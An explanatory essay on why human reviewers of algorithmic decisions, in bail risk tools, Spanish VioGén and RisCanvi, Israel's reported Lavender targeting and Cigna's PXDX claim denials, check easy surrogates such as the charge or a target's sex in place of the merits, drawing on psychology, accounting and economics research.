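# When human reviewers of AI decisions check an easy substitute instead of the decision

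## Risk tools, overrides and what a reviewer is meant to check

In human review of AI decisions, a computer system recommends an action and a person approves, changes or rejects it. Courts, prisons, police forces and social services make some decisions this way. The review protects people only if the reviewer examines whether the decision is right. A reviewer may instead make a surrogate check, which means deciding on the basis of some easy feature of the case, such as the name of the offence or the person's sex.

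Most of the evidence comes from criminal justice, where officials have long used risk tools. These are formulas or models that score how likely a person is to miss court, reoffend or be harmed. Many agencies also record each override, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation or risk level. According to a 2019 survey cited in *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023), close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used a risk tool before trial. The summary is from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps US courts use one of these tools.

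### A bail case from arrest to decision

The following case is invented, but the scoring rules are real. Police arrest Hall, a 31-year-old man, for taking power tools from a building site, and he is charged with felony theft. He has one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one felony conviction, for which he served six months in jail. He missed a court date last year and has no other charge pending.

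Before the hearing, an officer enters these facts into the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the tool that APPR supports. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) sets out the points. On the scale for failure to appear, Hall gets 1 point for a prior conviction and 2 for the missed date, for a total of 3 out of 7. On the scale for new criminal activity, he gets 1 point for the misdemeanour, 1 for the felony, 1 for the missed date and 2 for the jail term, for a total of 5 out of 13. A published table converts each total into a score from 1 to 6, and Hall scores 4 on both scales. A third scale gives only a yes-or-no flag for violence, which his record does not trigger.

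A locality turns these scores into a recommendation, or proposed action, by applying its own rule. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* explains that the PSA itself recommends neither release nor detention. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* is one such rule, a grid with one score down the side and the other along the top. Hall's scores of 4 and 4 put him at release level 2 of 3, so he would get reminders of his court dates and check in with the county at least twice a month. The county puts the chance of appearing in court at 71% for people with his first score, and the chance of staying free of arrest at 78% for people with his second. In the City of New Orleans grid, the same two scores lead to level 4 of 5, so a recommendation can be open to dispute even when the scores behind it are correct.

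The judge then decides, with more to consider than the scores. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells judges to take into account the nature and severity of the charges, what the prosecutor, the defence, victims and witnesses say, and the person's work, family and housing. Suppose Hall's lawyer says Hall missed last year's hearing because he was in hospital. The PSA counts a missed hearing whenever the court responded with a warrant or something similar, whatever the reason. Without that entry, Hall would score 2 and 3, and the Boone County grid would put him at level 1, with no supervision.

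There are four things the judge might now do.

She might judge the merits by asking for the hospital letter, then agree with the system and order level 2 if the dates do not match, or override it and order level 1 if they do. She might instead defer, which means adopting level 2 because the system produced it and not because she reached the same view.

Or she might make a surrogate check and ask only whether the charge is violent, without reading the hospital letter. It is not violent, so she approves level 2. If Hall had also been charged with assault for shoving a guard on his way out, the same question would have led her to override and order level 3, again without reading the letter, even though neither score in the grid depends on the current charge.

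Anyone reading the file afterwards would have trouble telling these judges apart. Careful agreement, deference and a surrogate check that ends in approval all leave the same entry: level 2 recommended, level 2 ordered. A surrogate check that ends in an override looks even better on file, because the judge has departed from the recommendation and given a respectable reason ("violent offence"). An inspector might notice a judge who always agrees with the tool, but a judge who checks only the charge is harder to spot because the record shows a plausible mixture of approvals and reasoned overrides.

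Deference also differs from automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated aid when other available evidence contradicts it. A judge who defers does no harm in a case where the recommendation happens to be right. She shows automation bias if she has the hospital letter with the right dates and still orders level 2 because of the scores.

Judges may properly consider the charge, so surrogate checks are hard to define by a list of forbidden features. APPR's guide gives the example of a person with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge. That person will score very low on the PSA, so many localities advise judges to consider a higher release level. But APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* says that automatic increases for serious charges can undermine the tool's research basis, and that a presumption should not rest on the charge alone. The two documents differ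 on what a local grid should contain, but both leave the judge to weigh the charge with everything else. A judge has made a surrogate check if the word "assault" settles her answer and nothing else in the case could have changed it.

### The tools

The PSA uses nine factors covering age, the current offence, criminal record and past court attendance. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, and many other counties and cities have adopted it.

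COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), sold by the US company Equivant, formerly Northpointe, is the best known of these tools because of a long dispute over whether it treats Black defendants fairly. The Level of Service family, which includes the LSI-R and the LS/CMI, grew out of clinical psychology and criminology, and officials in many countries use it in sentencing and probation. US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to classify people under supervision. Judicial policy lets them override its classification for listed reasons, including sex offences, persistent violence and mental health problems, according to *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*.

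Two Spanish systems, VioGén and RisCanvi, also recur. VioGén estimates the danger to a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner. A police officer fills in a form, a formula turns the answers into a risk level, and the officer can raise that level. The Spanish Interior Ministry's *Datos estadísticos* (2026) lists four levels (low, medium, high and extreme), each with protection measures that the police must apply. The ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) reported more than 7.1 million assessments since 2007 and introduced a new version, VioGén-2, from 30 June 2025. Staff in Catalan prisons use RisCanvi, a similar tool, in decisions on furlough, transfers and parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes a screening version with 10 items and a complete version with 43.

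Most of these tools are AI only in a loose sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk tools in the courts and concluded that most of those in use are simple statistical scales. They found only one real-world example of advanced machine learning, a Pennsylvania parole board system that combines many decision trees. The Catalan prison administration looked into machine learning for RisCanvi but dropped the idea because it promised no significant improvement.

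Even a simple tool can be closed to inspection. A judge or a defence lawyer can recompute Hall's PSA scores by hand, but Equivant publishes little about how COMPAS works. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that the psychologist in charge of VioGén declined to give reporters the formula. An officer who reviews a VioGén result can check the answers on the form but not how the result is calculated from them.

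### How often the tools are wrong

Suppose a court releases 100 people, 40 of whom a tool has labelled high risk. Police later rearrest 30 of the 100.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 18 | 22 |
| Labelled low risk | 12 | 48 |

The 22 people with a high-risk label and no rearrest are false positives. The 12 with a low-risk label whom police did rearrest are false negatives. With a lower threshold for the high-risk label, the tool would miss fewer of the 30 people who were rearrested but wrongly label more of the 70 who were not. Raising it would have the opposite effect. Choosing the threshold is a value judgment because it depends on how bad each kind of error is.

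"False-positive rate" can refer to two different percentages. One is the share of people who stayed out of trouble but got a high-risk label, which in the table is 22 of 70, or 31%. The other is the share of high-risk labels that were wrong, which is 22 of 40, or 55%. AlgorithmWatch's article on RisCanvi gives a false-positive rate of 82%, which is the second kind, the share of predicted reoffences that did not happen. By the first measure the rate was 43%. Both figures can be correct if about 11 in every 100 inmates reoffended, because when reoffending is rare, even a tool that sorts people fairly well will raise many false alarms. False negatives can also be more common for some groups than for others. An audit from the Catalan Department of Justice found that the screening version of RisCanvi underestimated the risk of self-inflicted harm more often for women, foreigners and people under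 30.

The usual summary measure, the AUC (area under the curve), does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random person who reoffends than to a random person who does not. For example, two people who reoffend might have scores of 5 and 2, and three who do not might have scores of 1, 3 and 4. Pairing each person in the first group with each person in the second gives six pairs. The 5 is higher than all three scores in the second group and the 2 is higher than only one, so the tool orders four of the six pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.67. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1.

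Real tools do about as well as this toy one. For pretrial tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a range of 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 people. For tools that police use, *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage* (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, 2025) found pooled values of 0.64 to 0.73, the lowest being for partner violence, which VioGén assesses. VioGén's own team reported 0.658 to 0.8 in 2017, but Fazel and colleagues found that studies with a tool's developers among the authors tend to overestimate its performance. They also rated 14 of their 16 main studies as having a high risk of bias, and most of the studies they reviewed did not report false positive and false negative rates.

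Tools of this quality leave a reviewer plenty to correct, though less than the AUC might suggest, because much of the error comes from future events that no one can foresee. If Hall goes home on level 2 and steals again, that does not prove the order was wrong given what the judge could have known. But the order is wrong if he is on level 2 only because of a hospital stay, even if he attends every hearing. A reviewer can catch this second kind of mistake, which may come from a false entry, a missing fact or a rule that does not suit the case.

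Outcomes are a poor guide to a reviewer's performance for another reason, the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases six of ten defendants with identical risk scores and detains the other four, and police rearrest one of the six. Nobody can observe what the four would have done at liberty, so the number rearrested if she had released all ten could be anywhere from one to five. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, point out that the judge's decisions determine which outcomes researchers see. As a result, a judge's mistake can come to light when she overrides the tool to release someone who then commits a crime, but not when she overrides it to detain someone who would have committed none.

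### Where a substitute can enter

An easy measure can take the place of the real one in the tool, in the review, or in the audit of the review.

The tool's designers want to predict crime, but their data record arrests. The Arnold Foundation called the PSA's second scale "new criminal activity" in 2016. APPR's *How the PSA Works* now uses the more accurate name "new criminal arrest". Many crimes never reach the police, and the gap between crimes and arrests varies with how heavily the police patrol a place. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies that predict missed court dates, which a court can record itself. The large literature on this substitution concerns the design of tools more than their human reviewers.

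In the surrogate check, the reviewer asks whether the charge is violent instead of whether level 2 is right for Hall. The auditor also substitutes an easier task, counting agreements or overrides instead of assessing how well people review. Whether human review works depends on these two substitutions, which are the subject from here on.

The Pretrial Services Agency for the District of Columbia publishes such a count. (The agency is separate from the risk tool with the same initials.) *PSA Performance Outcomes* (2026) lists "judicial concurrence" as one of the agency's four key outcomes, alongside court appearance and freedom from arrest. Other researchers call this the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the human decision matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. The agency aims for 68% to 72%. The rate was 69% in 2023 and 83% in 2025. The agency's *Key Performance Indicators*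 page describes the measure as a way to gauge how often judges concur, and it is adequate for that purpose. But the 14-point rise could mean that the recommendations improved, that the mix of cases changed, or that more judges were agreeing without reading the case.

Very high and very low agreement rates are no easier to interpret. Catalan officials estimate that staff match RisCanvi in at least 95% of cases, and a 2014 study found that Spanish police kept VioGén's result in 95%. In contrast, Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues found in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (2024) that judges in one southeastern US county followed the pretrial officers' recommendation in only 53% of 8,486 cases. (They call a stricter decision an override and a milder one an "underride"; here, "override" covers both.) Those judges may have weighed each case carefully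 or based their decisions on the charge.

An agreement rate is more informative when compared with the baseline agreement, which is how often the human would have matched the recommendation without seeing it. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues found 75.5% agreement when the judge saw the PSA and 69.9% when the judge did not, so most of the agreement would have occurred without it.

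Even this comparison measures only how much the recommendation influences reviewers. To find out whether reviewers notice mistakes, an auditor has to plant errors, which are cases with known wrong recommendations, among the real cases. The catch rate is the share of these wrong recommendations that a reviewer stops. If a reviewer stops 9 of 20 planted cases, the catch rate is 45%. The choice of errors matters as much as the number, because a judge who checks only whether the charge is violent will stop the cases where the mistake is obvious from the charge and pass every one that resembles Hall's.

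## Why a reviewer would answer an easier question

Psychologists, accounting researchers and economists have described how people substitute an easier task for a hard one. Few of their experiments involved anyone reviewing a computer's recommendation, so the theories offer predictions more than findings about a judge like Hall's. They differ most on whether she knows that she hasn't properly checked the recommendation. She may have decided that a proper check is not worth the trouble, or she may sincerely believe that she has made one.

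### Substitution without noticing

Kahneman and Frederick (2002) named one such drift "attribute substitution" in *Representativeness Revisited*. A person means to judge one property of something but judges another that comes to mind more easily, often without noticing the switch. Hall's judge means to decide whether level 2 suits him, but she first thinks of how bad the charge sounds and judges that instead.

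In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2003) describes a survey that asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the two answers barely correlated (0.12). When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66. Kahneman argues that the dating question evoked feelings about the students' love lives, which they then reported as their general happiness.

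In an older experiment, psychology graduate students read a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly, unsociable man who made corny puns, and ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. They knew that the sketch was based on unreliable tests, so they should have relied mainly on how many people study each field. Another group ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. The two groups' rankings correlated at 0.98. The likelihood ranking correlated negatively (−0.63) with the estimated size of the fields, because the experimenters had written the sketch to fit the smaller ones. The students had answered a question about resemblance, much as a judge does if she asks how closely Hall resembles a dangerous man.

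The theory also helps predict which feature a reviewer will substitute for the merits. Kahneman lists judgments that people make automatically, including similarity, surprise and whether a thing is good or bad. He adds that mentioning a familiar social group brings its stereotype to mind. A violent charge or the defendant's sex is therefore a likelier substitute than the dates on a hospital letter, which are informative only when compared with the court record.

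Expertise only partly protects a reviewer from answering an easier question. Kahneman and Frederick describe a 1969 survey of 84 people at psychology meetings, several of whom had written statistics textbooks. The respondents put too much confidence in small samples, even though most could have worked out the right answers with a rough calculation. Kahneman accepts that long practice can make quick judgment accurate, as it does for chess masters. But judges get less complete feedback than chess players, who find out who won, because judges never learn how the people they detained would have behaved if released.

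### When a measure replaces the aim

Accounting researchers study a similar mistake in companies, where managers sometimes act as though a measure of a strategy were the strategy itself. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named this surrogation. Building on Kahneman and Frederick's theory, they predicted that pay would affect how often it happens. In two experiments, surrogation was more common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim than when it depended on several.

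Surrogation could happen in two places in human review. A judge may treat Hall's score of 4 as the danger he poses, forgetting that one of the points behind it came from a hospital stay. Her superiors may treat the agreement rate as the quality of her work. The experiments on pay are more relevant to the superiors. Judges do not usually earn more for agreeing with a risk tool, but an agency that sets itself a target for agreement gives its managers a single measure to meet.

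Reviewers can put their effort into the wrong task even when they understand what they are supposed to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled workers who divide their effort among several tasks, some of which an employer can measure better than others. In the model, paying for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. The model can therefore explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses. If an office can count the cases a reviewer closes but cannot see how well she read them, it should expect her to close cases quickly, and a bigger bonus for each case would make her read them less well.

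### Leaning on the machine

Research on automation bias began with aircraft crews. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) dates the usual definition to 1996, when Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described people who use an automated cue instead of searching vigilantly for information. They separated commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

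In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed both automation bias and complacency, meaning lax monitoring of a machine, to where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the monitoring, so we would expect a judge with forty hearings before lunch to check less than one with ten. They also concluded that experts are as susceptible to these effects as novices, and that simple practice or training does not remove them. Later experiments complicate the link with workload. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kazim and Tomlinson, found automation bias in people with only one task when the machine's output was hard to verify. A further study suggested that having too little to do can also make people rely on the machine.

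Automation bias explains deference better than it explains surrogate checks. It predicts that a busy judge will approve level 2, but on its own it doesn't explain why the word "assault" would make her depart from that recommendation. Attribute substitution explains both, because either the recommendation or the charge can come to mind first. Three studies in the Netherlands, with 2,854 participants, are consistent with this. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. In one of the studies, however, participants relied more on a low score for a teacher when the teacher had a Moroccan name. Checking whether the score fits a stereotype would produce that difference, whereas a general trust in machines would not.

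### What a check is worth to the reviewer

A reviewer who understands exactly what she is doing may still choose the surrogate check. In a simple model, she makes a check when

error rate × catch rate × own loss from a missed error > cost of checking.

The left side is the average benefit of the check to the reviewer. Her own loss is the harm she suffers when she misses an error, such as a reprimand or a complaint she has to answer.

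This example uses invented numbers and measures both effort and losses in minutes of someone's time. It assumes that 2% of recommendations are wrong. A full check takes 10 minutes and catches 70% of the errors, while a surrogate check takes 0.3 minutes (18 seconds) and catches 8%. When an error is missed, the reviewer loses 300 minutes and the person affected loses 5,000, or about three and a half days.

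| | Cost | Catch rate | Return to the reviewer (loss of 300) | Return to the person affected (loss of 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check | 10 | 70% | 4.2 | 70 |
| Surrogate check | 0.3 | 8% | 0.48 | 8 |

The reviewer skips the full check because it would take her 10 minutes and save her only 4.2. She makes the surrogate check instead, which takes 0.3 minutes and saves 0.48, so the review fails even though she is neither biased nor confused. If she counted the loss to the person affected as her own, the full check would save 70 for the same 10 minutes and be well worth making.

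With these figures, a reviewer approves everything unread if her own loss is below about 188, makes the surrogate check if it is between 188 and 782, and makes the full check if it is above 782. Between 714 and 782, the full check is better for her than no check, but the surrogate check is better still. A modest amount of accountability can therefore move her from no check to a surrogate check without moving her to the full check.

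A more accurate tool can also make the review worse. Suppose the tool were wrong in 6% of cases instead of 2%. The full check would then return 12.6, so the reviewer would make it and miss 30% of the errors, leaving 1.8% of all cases wrong. At an error rate of 2%, she switches to the surrogate check and misses 92% of the errors, leaving 1.84% of all cases wrong. The tool makes a third as many errors, but the people it scores are no better off. This assumes that she corrects every error she catches and that her catch rate for each check stays the same, although tests with planted errors suggest that people miss errors more often when they are rare.

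The reviewer also has to guess the error rate, and her own checks lead her to guess too low because they miss most errors. When 2% of cases contain an error and the surrogate check catches 8% of those errors, she finds one in every 625 cases. If she takes that for the tool's real error rate, even the surrogate check no longer seems worth 18 seconds.

The reviewer also has more to lose from some missed errors than from others, since people can blame her for a mistaken release but will never discover a mistaken detention. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will therefore look for reasons to be stricter, and asking "Is the charge violent?" is a quick way to find them. The mistake in Hall's case makes his conditions too strict, so by this reasoning his judge has almost nothing to gain from reading the letter. A recommendation may further protect her from blame by giving her something to point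 to, and natural experiments with judges provide some evidence of this effect.

### The ceiling on a surrogate check

The 8% in the example has a limit built into it. For a reviewer who looks only at a surrogate,

catch rate = share of errors visible in the surrogate × chance of noticing them.

Suppose 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the mistake shows in the charge in 80 of them. A reviewer who looks only at the charge catches 4% of all the errors if she notices half of those 80, and 8% if she notices every one. Taking twice as long over each charge, or having a colleague reread it, would not help the other 920 people, because the mistakes in their cases don't show in the charge.

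Suppose the reviewer also has to ask whether the defendant had an excuse for any missed hearing, and this makes another 150 of the errors detectable. Even if she notices only 60% of the 230 errors she could now detect, she catches 13.8% of all the errors, which is more than she would catch by checking only the first question perfectly.

The formula counts only the errors that the reviewer stops, but a surrogate check can also create new ones. If the 1,000 errors are 2% of the caseload, the other 49,000 recommendations are correct. A reviewer who wrongly changes just 1% of those because the charge sounds bad introduces 490 errors and corrects at most 80.

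### Whether pressure would help

According to the effort model, a reviewer checks properly if she has enough to lose. If her own loss rises from 300 to 1,000, she switches to the full check. Kahneman doubts this, citing a review of experiments which found that high stakes do not eliminate departures from rational choice. He argues that people may put the extra effort into defending a decision they have already made. For example, a judge who expects to have to justify herself might spend her ten minutes writing a careful paragraph about the seriousness of assault.

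In Kahneman's account, people correct an intuitive judgment when something draws their attention to what they left out, and even then they usually correct it too little. Comparing options can draw their attention this way. In one experiment, traders who saw only one set of sports cards bid an average of $4.05 for a small set and $1.82 for a larger set made up of the same cards plus some in poor condition. Traders who saw both sets bid $2.89 for the small one and $3.32 for the larger one, so they no longer bid less for more cards, even though the stakes were no higher.

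The evidence is mixed on whether thinking harder reduces surrogation. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that people who took longer to respond and showed more brain activity surrogated less. This is a correlation, and people who keep the real aim in mind may take longer because they have more to weigh. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers who had chosen the strategy surrogated less, while deliberating about the strategy made no detectable difference. Having the real aim in mind while thinking seems to matter more than how much people think.

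Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that the effect of pressure depends on what the reviewer has to answer for. Having to answer for wrong decisions gives her a reason to read the file, but if she has to answer for her agreement rate or speed, more pressure gives her a stronger reason not to. Accountability is therefore most likely to help a reviewer who knows her check is superficial, has time for a better one and will face questions about the decision itself. It should help much less if she believes she has already judged the merits.

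Kazim and Tomlinson report that people may examine a system's output more closely when a missed problem would be more serious, which counts in favour of the effort model. But the seriousness of a mistake isn't the same as how much the reviewer would suffer for it, and in bail cases the two can differ greatly.

### Quasi-automation

The theories so far concern the reviewer's thinking or her pay. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, looks at the job itself. He calls an otherwise fully automated system quasi-automation when a person serves only as a rubber stamp. One of his cases is the self-driving car, where a driver needs around 10 seconds to take back basic control and 30 to 40 to regain adequate control, but an accident may happen faster. Another is a border officer who acts on a computer's suggestion about which air passengers to search, where guards have an average of 12 seconds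 to assess a traveller. The third is a Facebook moderator who has a few seconds for each post. The evidence is uneven, since the delays for drivers come from experiments, while Wagner's view that officers would rarely ignore the computer rests partly on conversations with people who know the work.

Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation: the operator has little time, weak qualifications for the task, heavy legal liability, poor support, a system she must adapt to, incomplete information, or too little authority to change the result. He wants to see operators use their authority, and treats very rare disagreement as evidence that they lack it.

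The sign about liability and the effort model seem to conflict, but they are compatible once we account for time. In the model, a reviewer does the full check when she has enough to lose. Wagner thinks that when an operator carries heavy liability, her employer has probably put her there to take the blame. A border officer with 12 seconds cannot make a ten-minute check, whatever she stands to lose, so extra liability only makes her more anxious about the quick look. Wagner argues that liability should rise and fall with a person's real power over the decision.

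His test of disagreement is less reliable, because a judge who overrides the tool whenever the charge is violent would pass it. She may even have plenty of time, a law degree and the whole file.

### A formal test of involvement

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to define a token human precisely. They use the oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here, the outside source is a person. A question to her counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. She may also be able to stop the machine, but a stop does not count as an output.

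This gives them three setups. In trivial monitoring, the program asks no real queries, so the person can only let it finish or halt it. In an endpoint action, it asks exactly one, at the end, and her answer is the output. In an involved interaction, it asks more than one, with no necessary limit on the number. (Mathematicians would call the endpoint action a many-one reduction and the involved interaction a Turing reduction, two standard ways of solving one problem with the help of answers to another.)

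Hall's case could be handled in any of these ways. If the court's software proposed level 2 and the judge could only accept it or halt the process, she would be a trivial monitor. If she could choose between levels 1, 2 and 3, she would be performing an endpoint action. The interaction would be involved if the software asked whether Hall had an excuse for the missed hearing, recalculated his scores, and then chose its next question based on the result. Chiodo and colleagues favour the last arrangement because it gives people more influence and reveals more of what the machine is doing.

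An inspector can use the classification to find reviews that cannot work, without watching any reviewers. The inspector goes through each answer a reviewer might give and checks whether it could change the output. If none could, more training or diligence won't help.

The label "trivial monitor" is less helpful when stopping the machine is itself a decision. If a system recommends detention and a judge's refusal means the defendant goes home, her power to refuse may be his most valuable protection. Yet she counts as a trivial monitor unless the analyst lists release among the outputs. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role, but the word "trivial" suggests otherwise.

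The number of queries is also a poor measure of how hard the reviewer's job is. A program could ask her 20 yes-or-no questions, or it could ask her to choose once from a list of all 1,048,576 combinations of answers. Chiodo and colleagues point out that the two designs can be mathematically much the same, but only the first is practical for a human. Under the effort model, they differ because checking the list takes far more effort.

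More queries do not guarantee better ones either. In an appendix, Chiodo and colleagues concede that a real query could be as pointless as asking the person what 1 + 1 is. They also warn that a long exchange can tire people, hide superficial engagement, and make it harder to say whose input caused a mistake. Under the effort model, that last effect could weaken the review, since a reviewer whom nobody can blame has less to lose.

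The larger gap is that the formalism describes the machine but not how the reviewer reasons. Chiodo and colleagues represent the reviewer as a function from questions to answers, and they deliberately assume nothing about how she reaches those answers. A judge who reads the hospital letter, one who defers and one who looks only at the charge therefore all count as performing the same endpoint action.

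Let *x* be the whole case file, including the recommendation, and let *s*(*x*) be the recommendation and the charge alone. A judge makes a surrogate check on the charge if her order depends only on *s*(*x*), so that any two files with the same recommendation and charge get the same order. To test for this, an inspector would have to change only the hospital letter and see whether the judge's order changed.

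## What reviewers say they check

Asking reviewers is a simpler way to find out what they check. Their answers are the best evidence of what a check involves, because many files record only the recommendation and the approval. But the answers don't reliably show how common a check is, since the few reviewers who talk to reporters or researchers chose to do so and may not be typical. Reviewers also rarely learn whether their checks improved the decisions.

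### Listening for a man's voice

The clearest account of reviewers checking an easy substitute comes from the war in Gaza. *Lavender* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to pick people to bomb. They said that a system called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, based on their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army chose a threshold, and at one point 37,000 people were above it.

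A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell from the voice. The army assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake, because the military wings of the two groups have no women. If the target was male, B. had permission to bomb him, subject to an assessment of expected civilian harm. Only B. gave the 20-second figure, but the article attributes the rule of checking the target's sex to several officers.

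The officers said they had checked more at first. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred targets by hand and found that Lavender was correct for 90% of them. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without asking why it had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence.

The known error rate of 10% comes from that sample, and the later rate may have been higher. B. said officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and that a broader definition of "Hamas operative" sometimes included police and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who graded the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct results.

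The officers described several ways Lavender went wrong. Checking the sex of the person it marked reveals some of these mistakes only when that person is a woman.

| What went wrong | Would a check of sex reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A militant gave his phone to his wife | Yes |
| A militant gave his phone to his son, his brother or another man | No |
| A man has the same name and nickname as a militant | No |
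| A policeman or male civil defence worker communicates in similar patterns to a militant | No |
| A militant's relative communicates in similar patterns | Only if the relative is female |

According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes involved a phone that a militant had passed to another man, so the check missed the most common kind of error.

A woman's voice was strong evidence of a mistake, but a man's voice was very weak evidence that the target was correct. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 targets were wrong and that 20 of them, to invent a figure, were women. A perfect check of sex would remove the 20 women and leave 980 men, 80 of them wrongly marked. Hearing a man's voice would reduce the chance of a mistake only from 10% to 8.2%. The officers could catch at most 20% of the mistakes, however carefully they listened, because a surrogate check can catch only the mistakes that the surrogate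 reveals.

The officers' reasons fit the effort model better than they fit Kahneman's theory of unnoticed substitution. B. knew he was adding almost nothing. He said his superiors shouted at the officers to produce more targets. Another officer argued that only senior commanders were worth the time it took to verify a target, and that the army had to accept some mistakes with junior militants. B. also defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical process more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right that grief made people worse judges of targets, but that is a reason to check the soldiers' work as well as the machine's.

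The Israeli army (IDF) rejects this account. It told *The Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a separate statement, it called reports that its tools select targets autonomously "completely false".

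The officers contradict the army about the rules as well as the practice, because they said the protocol required them to check only a person's sex. Even if the army is right about the rules, its directive doesn't show what officers did under pressure. There is also evidence from outside the group of six that the army ranked people. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described ranking people by their likeness to known militants and setting a threshold. He stressed that humans make the final decisions, but that doesn't show how long they spend on each one.

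Legal commentators have had to work from the same disputed facts. Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) accepts the officers' account and criticises checking the target's sex as a superficial substitute for properly assessing whether the target is legitimate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and notes that the army does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

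The officers dated the approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war, but one of them, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, so it is unknown how many people's cases got the 20-second check.

### Denials in batches

The evidence on the US health insurer Cigna includes timing records as well as testimony. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna's doctors handled these reviews with a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna drew up a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness. Software compared each claim with the list and flagged mismatches, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims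 over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At about 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 claims would have taken about 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed. At ten minutes each, her claims would have taken more than 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too short to read a patient's file, but the average doesn't show what they did look at. Former employees said that the doctors submitted the denials without ever opening the files, which is deference. Two former doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's sex, so they could not have made even B.'s check. The software made the surrogate check by testing whether the diagnosis matched the list, and the doctors signed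 the denials.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D because of bone pain. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a patient would normally need a test to find one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his record, saw that the test had confirmed a deficiency, and ruled in his favour. As the second Cigna doctor's mistake shows, a longer review can still fail if the reviewer asks a poor question.

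Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had handled, and it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Cigna could therefore see how fast its doctors worked, but patients would never appeal most wrong denials. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts fast, shallow work under these conditions. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, defended the system, saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. His argument depends on the list being right in nearly every case, and neither the timing records nor one successful appeal shows how often it was wrong.

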